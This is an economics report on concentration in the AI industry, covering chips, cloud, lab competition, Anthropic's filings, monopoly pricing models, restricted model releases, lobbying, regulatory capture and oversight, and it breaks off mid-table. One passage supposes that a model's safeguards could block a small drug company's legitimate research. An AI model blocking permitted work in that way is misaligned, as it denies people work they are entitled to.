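An insurer that uses AI to read claims may depend on four kinds of supplier. It buys a claims application from a software company, which pays an AI lab to use its model. The lab often rents data centres from a cloud company, which fills them with specialised chips from a chipmaker. The table uses figures from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD's 2026 policy brief.

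| Layer | What it supplies | Evidence on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs) in 2023 |
| Cloud computing | Rented computing power | The three largest companies had 74% of the world market in 2023 |
| Models | General-purpose AI | 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024 |
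| Applications | Software built on models | No market shares, but a risk that default settings and bundling favour a few products |

The chip and cloud market shares predate most of the current investment boom. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Spending on that scale could have strengthened the leaders or brought in competitors.

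The shares also measure AI computing imperfectly. The cloud figure includes ordinary services such as website hosting. The GPU figure leaves out Google's AI chips (TPUs), which compete with Nvidia's. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic has signed up for five gigawatts of TPU capacity from Google and the chip company Broadcom.

Some companies operate in several layers. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, develops the Gemini models and builds them into its email and office software. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that this can benefit customers, because separate companies each add their own markup. Suppose some computing costs $10 to provide, and a cloud company and a lab each add 50%. The customer pays $22.50, whereas a single company that added 50% once would charge $15.

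But a company that owns several layers can also refuse to supply its competitors, charge them more, or include its own AI in software that customers already need. It can gain some of the same advantages without a formal merger. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid $650 million to license its technology. Korinek and Vipra describe such deals as acquisitions by proxy.

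### How hard do AI labs compete?

The OECD measures competition between labs by looking at which models offer the best quality for their price. Suppose model A scores 60 on a set of tests and costs $1, model B scores 80 and costs $3, and model C scores 75 and costs $4. A and B are reasonable choices, but C is not, because B is better and cheaper. The OECD calls the set of models like A and B the AI economic frontier. The number of developers with a model on it has risen from two to eight in three years, and a typical stay lasts only a few months.

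Early fears of a monopoly have so far proved wrong. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a large technical lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

The best models had also become close substitutes. Korinek and Vipra used a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The probability that people prefer the higher-ranked model is

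P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the difference between the two models' scores. The top two models were 37 points apart, so people preferred the leader's answer only about 55% of the time. When products are this similar, each seller can win many customers by charging slightly less, which pushes prices down towards the cost of serving one more customer. However, models that give equally good chat answers may still differ a lot on long tasks for agents.

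The number of developers doesn't show how sales are divided, since two of 47 developers could make nearly all the money. The OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few firms dominate it, and notes that market shares are hard to obtain. Korinek and Vipra cite data showing that OpenAI and Microsoft, which both relied on GPT-4, together received 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. By October 2026, slightly more businesses in Kharazian's payment records paid Anthropic than OpenAI. Those records count customers rather than spending, but they suggest that OpenAI has lost its early dominance among business customers, probably more to one other large lab than to dozens of small ones.

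### Falling prices and rising margins

A lab's markup can rise while its prices fall if its costs fall faster, so we need to know what happened to costs as well as prices.

Anthropic's accounts give a rare view of both, because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1,300% higher than a year earlier, while the cost of serving tokens to customers rose by 135%. The table uses those growth rates to estimate the 2025 figures.

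| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of serving tokens | about $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Revenue divided by that cost | about 1.1 | about 6.8 |

Korinek and Vipra remarked in late 2024 that labs' prices barely covered their variable costs, and the 2025 ratio is consistent with that. A year later, Anthropic was earning almost seven times what it spent on serving tokens. Its models may have become cheaper to run, or customers may have moved to more expensive ones. Either way, competition did not force Anthropic to pass all of the difference on to customers.

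This ratio is a rough guide to the markup because it compares totals rather than the price and cost of one more token. It also leaves out the cost of developing models. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the same six months. That spending and the cost of serving tokens added up to about 74% of revenue, before most salaries and other expenses.

So far, Anthropic's profits have been small relative to its sales. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results from the company's amended filing of November 2.

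| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but the loss is weak evidence about competition because most of it was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

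Competition seems to have affected Anthropic's third quarter. The company estimated that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. That is only about 3% of the revenue it would otherwise have earned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to customers' disappointment with some of Anthropic's models when an OpenAI model was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

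These results suggest that a leading lab can charge far more than it costs to serve a customer, but has to keep spending on new models to do so. If it could cut that spending without losing many customers, that would be much stronger evidence of market power.

### How adoption could strengthen the labs

Every new customer helps pay for the next model. Korinek and Vipra divide a lab's costs into a large fixed cost for training a model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for each answer.

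The fixed costs of developing models limit how many labs can survive. Suppose customers pay the labs a combined $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each lab must spend $10 billion a year on development to stay competitive. The market can then support at most six labs. If development costs triple while the combined surplus only doubles, it can support at most four. If the surplus instead quadruples, it can support up to eight. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing to train leading models had roughly tripled every year, but they are unsure whether development costs or the money available to cover them will rise faster.

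Korinek and Vipra compare the market with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money through years of fierce competition before a few became dominant. Language models lack one cause of that dominance, because a person gains little from other people using the same chatbot. Labs can learn from their users' conversations, but this is not the main way models improve. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit if the usefulness of additional data falls quickly enough.

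AI could give one lab a lasting lead. A lab with a better model can use it to write code and run research, which helps it build the next model sooner. Suppose two labs start with equally good models and improve them by 20% and 15% a year. The leader's advantage grows from 4% after one year to about 24% after five. If its better model also speeds up its research, the advantage grows faster. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the laggard may catch up. The lead has changed hands often so far, which suggests that using AI to build better AI has not been enough to keep one lab ahead.

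Investors in Anthropic are nevertheless betting partly on this effect. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If the rivals also succeed, faster research would not give any one lab a monopoly.

Agents may also make it harder for customers to switch suppliers. A company can move from one chatbot to another in a day, but an agent that processes invoices needs access to the accounting system, instructions for unusual cases and a record of reliable work. Suppose a rival lab offers an equally good agent for $2 million a year, but switching would cost the company $500,000. If the company expects to stay with its next supplier for only a year, its current lab can charge almost 25% more than the rival without losing its business. If it expects to stay for five years, the switching cost works out to $100,000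 a year, and the lab can charge only about 5% more.

Labs may compete harder for new customers because they know that customers are valuable once tied in. A rival could also pay for a customer's move. Switching costs are most harmful when early customers commit before they understand how expensive leaving will be. The OECD expects security worries to add to these costs as agents gain access to more company systems. Customers may then prefer to buy AI and security software together from one large technology company.

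### How large customers could weaken the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their revenue from a small share of businesses. A lab that depends on a few large customers has to worry about losing any one of them.

*What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two largest customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. In 2026, its five largest together provided about 25%, and none provided more than 10%. Each large customer therefore has less power over Anthropic than the top two had in 2025, although the company still expects to depend on a limited number of customers.

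Most of Anthropic's customers can also leave easily. Enterprise customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Kahn, much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice.

Many businesses already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of the labs' customers resell their models. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, notes that the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot let users choose among several labs' models. If one lab raises its prices, these tools' makers can encourage users to switch to another lab's models.

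The number of Anthropic customers spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February 2026 to over 1,000 by early April. Futurum Group interprets this as a sign of pricing power. The increase shows strong demand, but it doesn't show whether customers would stay if prices rose. Some may have spent more because the price was attractive.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what labs can charge. Suppose an open model costs $1 in computing to check a contract and gets 10% of contracts wrong, and each mistake costs $20 to fix. Checking a contract then costs $3 on average. If a lab's model gets only 2% wrong, fixing its mistakes costs an average of $0.40 per contract, so a customer should pay up to $2.60 to use it. Once the open model's error rate falls to 5%, the lab can charge at most $1.60, even if no customer switches. This limit is weaker for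 tasks that open models cannot yet do, or for companies without the staff to run them.

Anthropic is trying to keep its customers longer by offering cheaper tokens to those that commit to spending a minimum amount over several years. A competitor can then win only the business that the contract doesn't cover. Such contracts were still a small part of Anthropic's business in June, when customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company's revenue for one quarter.

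These discounts could also widen the gap between firms that use AI, because a bank that promises to spend $50 million can negotiate a lower price, while a small accounting firm probably pays the list price. Large buyers' bargaining power may therefore reduce the labs' market power while widening the cost gap between large and small users.

### The labs' own suppliers

Much of the money that customers pay for AI goes to the companies that provide computing power. Anthropic's first filing disclosed at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, about 82% of it from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Anthropic owes much of this even if its customers leave. By November, its total commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, had reached $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion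 Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

Suppliers of computing power have a strong position while it is scarce. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It plans to replace some of this expensive computing with its own dedicated infrastructure. A shortage can raise prices even if no supplier has lasting market power, but large cloud companies can benefit from the shortage for a long time when new supply takes years to build.

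Cloud companies also control some of the sales channels for AI. McEachran reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, and about the same share went through its cloud providers in 2026. Anthropic now depends less on individual customers but about as much on these channels. Google also competes directly with Anthropic.

Cloud companies could use this position to favour their own models, for example by listing them first or discounting storage for customers who choose them. Owning shares in an AI lab would give them much less control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. But a supplier could still influence a lab without a vote if it can delay the lab's next training run.

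If adoption keeps growing, the companies that own chips and data centres, rather than the labs, may therefore have the most market power. The labs' huge commitments to buy computing power also make it harder for new labs to enter. A new lab would have to find computing power that established labs have not already reserved, and persuade investors to pay for it before the lab has customers.

### What a monopoly supplier could do

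*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines what would happen to an economy if one company controlled the supply of AI. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how much market power AI companies have. In its main model, firms in one industry can use AI to replace their less skilled workers. They buy the AI from a foreign supplier, so the supplier's profits leave the country. Athey and Scott Morton think this also approximates a country whose own AI companies' profits reach few people.

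The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit that a firm produces with AI, like a price per token, and an access fee that each firm pays once, however much it produces. The most it can charge for usage without driving firms back to their old methods is

p = c × (F ÷ (F + A))^(1 ÷ (e − 1)) − s

where c is the cost of producing a unit without AI, s is the cost of the skilled labour that a firm still needs, F is a firm's other fixed costs, A is the access fee, and e is the percentage of sales volume that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%.

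Suppose a product costs $10 to make without AI, $6 for less skilled workers and $4 for skilled ones. Each firm has fixed costs of $1 million, e is 5, and customers spend $100 million a year on the industry's products. The markup is then 1.25, so without AI the price is $12.50 and the industry can support 20 firms. The table shows what happens with AI if wages and total spending stay the same.

| AI supply | Access fee | Usage fee | Firms | Product price | AI supplier's revenue |
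|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing suppliers | None | $1.00 | 20 | $6.25 | $16.0 million |
| Monopoly, usage fee only | None | $6.00 | 20 | $12.50 | $48.0 million |
| Monopoly, both fees | $1 million | $4.41 | 10 | $10.51 | $51.9 million |

In the model, AI halves the product's price from $12.50 when AI suppliers compete. A monopolist that charges only for usage takes the whole $6 that firms save on labour, so the price stays at $12.50. If the monopolist adds a second fee, the price falls to $10.51, but half of the firms disappear. Because customers value variety, the loss of choice exactly cancels the benefit of the lower price.

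The example also shows why limiting only one fee may not help. If a regulator capped the usage fee at $4.41, the monopolist could introduce a $1 million access fee and earn more than before. Athey and Scott Morton therefore argue that a government regulating prices should control both fees. In practice, a contract with a minimum spend combines the two, because a customer pays the minimum even if it uses less.

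In the model, workers can lose twice, an outcome Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". When AI replaces less skilled workers, they have to find jobs elsewhere, which pushes down wages there. If the AI supplier then raises its fees, goods become more expensive. A small increase in the price of AI doesn't bring the old jobs back, because firms have already rebuilt their production around it.

The model implies that adopting AI may not make a firm much more profitable, because most of the gain could go to its supplier even if the firm produces more with fewer workers. The model cannot show whether leading firms would pull ahead of laggards, because it treats all firms in the AI-using industry as identical. A fixed access fee would probably be hardest on small firms.

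Today's market differs from this monopoly because several labs compete and customers can also use open models. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that both can limit a supplier's power, and that the hope of high profits may encourage companies to develop better AI. Their model is most useful for showing what could be lost if that competition disappears.

### Choosing who gets the strongest models

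A lab can affect competition between its customers by deciding which of them may use its best model. In 2023, OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to some companies, including the language-learning company Duolingo, the payments company Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley. Korinek and Vipra argue that this gave these companies an advantage over their competitors.

Anthropic had a stronger reason to limit access in April 2026. It judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding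 them was less clear.

The safety argument is that defenders need time before attackers get similar tools. By this argument, large companies might get access first because one repair to a popular operating system protects millions of people, including customers of the company's competitors, while a repair to a small firm's booking system protects only a few.

Releasing a model only to selected companies can strengthen those that already dominate their markets. If two companies sell security software and only the larger one has the restricted model, it can find flaws in its own product sooner, advertise that it has the best AI, and train its staff to use the model months before its competitor can. The OECD's brief cites the restricted Mythos release as an example of how early partnerships with established companies can confer "an undue competitive advantage". It also warns that these partnerships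 can make the chosen companies more reluctant to change suppliers, because they have built their work around a model that others don't offer.

Anthropic later began releasing two versions of its strongest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An accounting firm should lose little by using Fable, but a small drug company that cannot get Mythos might be at a disadvantage if the safeguards block legitimate research.

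This arrangement threatens competition less than a private list of partners, if small organisations have a realistic chance of approval. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rules against discrimination, like those for electricity companies, could prevent labs from shutting some businesses out. Such a rule could still let a lab refuse unsafe customers, if the lab applied the same published conditions to everyone. Even then, a large bank with its own security department would meet the conditions more easily than a small one.

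The OECD's criticism of the Mythos release is a judgement about incentives, and its brief does not estimate how much the selected companies gained. To measure this, researchers would need to compare their sales and security failures with those of similar companies that wanted access but did not get it, because the companies Anthropic chose were probably already ahead. A few months' head start may make little difference to sales, but if the same companies got each new model first, they would always have better AI than their competitors.

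## Does economic weight give AI labs political influence?

OpenAI and Anthropic now spend two to three times as much on lobbying as before, and AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. There is much less evidence that this money changed policy. The labs' backers funded opposing sides, and many of the candidates they supported lost. Research on other industries shows that companies lobby more after they merge, but the labs have grown mainly by selling more AI.

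### Why bigger firms lobby more

Economists including Luigi Zingales have warned that concentrated industries can harm consumers through politics as well as prices. A dominant firm can lobby for rules that keep competitors out, then spend some of the protected profits on more lobbying. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) explains why competition weakens the incentive to do this.

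The table uses a simple version of their model. Customers buy Q million units of a product when the price is 11 − Q dollars, and each unit costs $1 to make. A new rule then burdens a rival product, so customers will pay $2 more for this one.

| | Two competing firms, combined profit | One merged firm, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | $22.2 million | $25.0 million |
| With the rule | $32.0 million | $36.0 million |
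| Value of the rule | $9.8 million | $11.0 million |

The rule is worth less to the competing firms because both respond by producing more, which holds down the price. Each also gets only half of the $9.8 million, even if it pays for all the lobbying. A $6 million campaign would therefore pay off for the merged firm but not for either competitor acting alone.

Cowgill and colleagues tested this idea on companies registered with the US securities regulator from 1999 to 2017. They counted merging companies as one even before the merger, so that combining two lobbying budgets would not look like an increase. They first followed lobbying before and after each merger, controlling for other trends. They also used a second method, based on the fact that mergers come in waves across the economy and some companies are more exposed to these waves than others.

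With both methods, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year after the average merger, or about 15 to 35%. The increase was larger when the companies were big or belonged to the same industry. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and not all of those estimates were statistically significant. Mergers also made companies 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team. Once a company had such a team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

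The economists also checked two other explanations. Companies might lobby to get a merger approved, but spending did not rise noticeably beforehand. They might also lobby to defend themselves because a larger company attracts more political attacks, but their earnings calls showed no increase in political risk.

This is good evidence that mergers lead to more lobbying, but it doesn't show that the lobbying worked. Industries can also become concentrated without mergers. Cowgill and colleagues cite a study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry's sales are and how concentrated its lobbying is. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors that have not merged, so in this model they should have less reason than a monopoly to lobby for policies that help the whole industry.

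### Lobbying by the labs and large technology companies

American companies have to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. The table shows figures from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which reports the Financial Times's analysis of these disclosures.

| Company | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
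| Microsoft | about $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

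These sums are small compared with total federal lobbying, which LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* puts at $5.33 billion for 2025. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million every quarter, their annual spending would equal about 0.6% of that total. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that a broader group of 11 technology, social media and AI companies, together with their trade associations, spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, their annual spending would equal about 1.5% of the 2025 total.

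The labs' lobbying spending has also grown much more slowly than their revenue. Anthropic's lobbying spending nearly tripled while its revenue grew 14-fold, and the spending came to about two cents for every $100 of revenue.

Growth may not be the main reason for the increase. POGO notes that members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. A lab of any size would have reason to hire lobbyists when so many bills could affect it. The totals also don't show what a company lobbied for, and POGO points out that some AI companies favour more oversight.

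### Election spending in 2026

Most of the election money went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees have opposite aims.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
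| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, and its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |

Anthropic donated to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money not be used for elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

Estimates of the AI industry's political money differ because some count gifts and others count spending. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts $180 million in gifts to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. It is by Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for stricter limits on political money. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

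More than a quarter of that $79 million went to one contest, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of official filings gives a lower total of $21.3 million for both sides. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a winner who clearly shared its views. Public First's candidate lost even though the group spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

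The networks were more cautious in the general election, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested races by late October. Leading the Future's largest expenditure was $4.8 million for the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

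However, wins and losses are a poor measure of influence. Money spent on a safe seat can't change the result, but it may earn the goodwill of someone who is certain to enter Congress. Large sums can also discourage politicians who were never targets. A state legislator who saw what Leading the Future spent against Bores might drop an AI bill, and that wouldn't show up in election results. According to Sledge, AI's political committees follow a model from the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties.

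The division between the networks is better evidence that the labs do not act as a single political force. The $15 million that Public First spent on Bores contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A lab can, however, support regulation and still try to shape it in its own favour.

### How companies could capture regulation

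*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, it is capture if a lab persuades officials to drop a safety test that would have prevented serious harm, but not if it persuades them to drop a duplicate form, because the public loses nothing.

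The researchers held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts looked at a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider |
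| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at dinners and other events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold unfavourable facts and publicise favourable ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives because of their expertise or fame |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage, which then influences officials |

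These counts show what the experts thought was important, not how much each channel changed policy.

Companies can set the policy agenda without saying anything false. They may tell officials that regulation would help China win an AI race, which shifts the discussion from safety to competition. They can also publish their own safety rules, which then become the starting point for legislation. One expert said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do. Wei and colleagues stress that such influence is not always harmful, since governments need companies' expertise and voluntary rules can be useful.

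A company can manage information more easily when only it has the facts. Experts complained, for example, that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the dominant companies control so many of the resources and regulators depend on them for expertise.

Staff who move between government and industry can bring contacts as well as knowledge. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, the former minister Cédric O co-founded the AI lab Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, but several expected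 them to matter more once there were rules to enforce.

Government contracts could give companies another kind of influence. Campaign Legal Center notes that the software company Palantir builds custom AI systems for government agencies, including in defence. An agency that depends on a company's system may be reluctant to restrict that company. But contracts also give officials power over the supplier, because they can switch to another company.

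Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or never pass. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to limit competition, and one expert said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs billions of dollars. These views differ from the usual economic account, in which established firms lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that technology companies have rarely sought such protection in recent decades.

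### What later research has found

The most direct test since then concerns the information companies give regulators. American agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments before they issue a rule. If companies capture regulators by supplying most of the technical evidence, their comments should contain more of this evidence than comments from other people.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulation.

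Tran and colleagues measured what commenters cited, not what regulators believed, and their study can't cover private meetings. A company may not need to cite much research if officials already know its position. Earlier work by Yackee and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues review, found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. Love, whom they also cite, examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the rule. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them.

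*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes regulatory capture as an emergency. It lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to influence public debate and knowledge, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing law. One of the most frequent justifications was that regulation stifles innovation.

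Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and their counts don't show how often it succeeds. News articles also tend to cover conflicts and scandals. An attempt to influence policy can count as an instance in their data, whereas Wei and colleagues require a policy that harms the public interest. Both studies agree that much of the companies' influence comes from how they frame the debate, which lobbying disclosures hardly reveal.

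The EU's AI Act shows how hard it can be to tell whether lobbying succeeded. Companies fought to keep general-purpose models out of the law, and lawmakers included them anyway. But according to Birhane and colleagues, successive drafts weakened the accompanying code of practice until its human rights protections were optional. Before the Act was fully in force, the European Commission also took up the industry's call to simplify it.

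The labs have more money than most of their opponents, but their economic weight can also create opposition, because their growth requires large, visible data centres. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

### Do firms that use AI lobby with the labs?

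Firms that depend on AI could become the labs' political allies. A bank that has rebuilt its customer service around a model would suffer if a new law delayed the next version or made it more expensive. If thousands of such firms complained to their representatives, they would probably have more influence than a lab's own lobbyists.

But users and suppliers of AI also have conflicting interests. Suppose a hospital group pays a lab $10 million a year and expects to pay another $1 million in compensation for the AI's mistakes. A safety rule that raised the lab's price by 2% would cost the hospitals $200,000, so they might join the lab in opposing it. A law that made the lab pay the compensation could save the hospitals up to $1 million, so they and the lab would be on opposite sides. The lab would probably raise its price to cover the claims, so the hospitals' net saving would depend on whether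 the lab could prevent mistakes more cheaply than they could.

Companies have already disagreed over who should carry such duties. Wei and colleagues interviewed a European expert who described attempts to shift requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. Large customers also want lower prices and equal access to the strongest models, which puts them at odds with the labs even when both dislike a proposed rule.

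Organised business has mostly sided with the labs on regulation. A congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues describe an open letter, signed by hundreds of chief executives, that presents innovation and regulation as alternatives. But a trade association may not represent what most of its members want, because the largest companies often have more control over it. Cowgill and colleagues cite research showing that firms in industries with a few large companies tend to lobby individually, while those in more competitive industries rely on trade associations. Small firms that use AI may therefore have no separate voice on liability or prices.

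Some industries that use AI may also want protection from it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that doctors, lawyers, banks, media companies and educators would press a central AI regulator to protect their own interests. A law firm could use AI to draft contracts and still support a rule that only a qualified lawyer may sell legal advice. This prediction is about incentives and isn't evidence of actual lobbying, but it suggests that wider adoption won't automatically unite industries in lobbying for the labs.

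None of these studies traces the labs' political influence to unequal AI adoption. The link is plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their revenue from a small share of businesses, but their political spending is so small relative to that revenue that they could afford it without concentrated adoption. Anthropic's lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 equaled only about 0.3% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, when its sales were far smaller. Much of the election money came from the personal fortunes of investors and executives, who could have spent it even if every firm used AI equally.

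## What does concentration mean for the oversight of advanced AI?

Oversight is easier to organise when only a few AI labs lead the field, but the labs still control most of the evidence overseers need. In November 2026, an outside evaluator concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. Competition also pushes labs to hurry, while an agreement to slow down could break antitrust law. A fault in one popular model can affect many business users at once.

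### Why fewer labs could be easier to oversee

A government with 20 inspectors who understand how labs train large models could assign five to each lab if it had to oversee only four. If it had to oversee all 47 developers of language models that the OECD counted in April 2026, more than half would get no inspector.

An overseer can also compare a few labs directly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit evaluation group METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. In September, the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited those four companies to a single hearing. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether safety tests before release should be compulsory.

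But regulators often depend on the labs to report their own failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap ended in April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it in a report in August.

A regulator may also hesitate to act against a lab that many businesses rely on. Suppose 5,000 companies run their customer service on one model, and it turns out to have a serious flaw. Suspending the model would interrupt service at all 5,000. If ten labs each served 500 of the companies, suspending one lab's model would interrupt service at only 500.

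The small number of experts creates another kind of dependence. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of a second committee objected that Matt Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still leading a British public research funder.

### Why labs hurry, and why agreeing to slow down is risky

Competition can make it expensive for AI labs to be cautious. Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to delay a new model by two months for more safety tests. The table shows one lab's expected profit, after allowing for the cost of accidents.

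| | Rival delays | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab delays | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Lab hurries | $12 billion | $8 billion |

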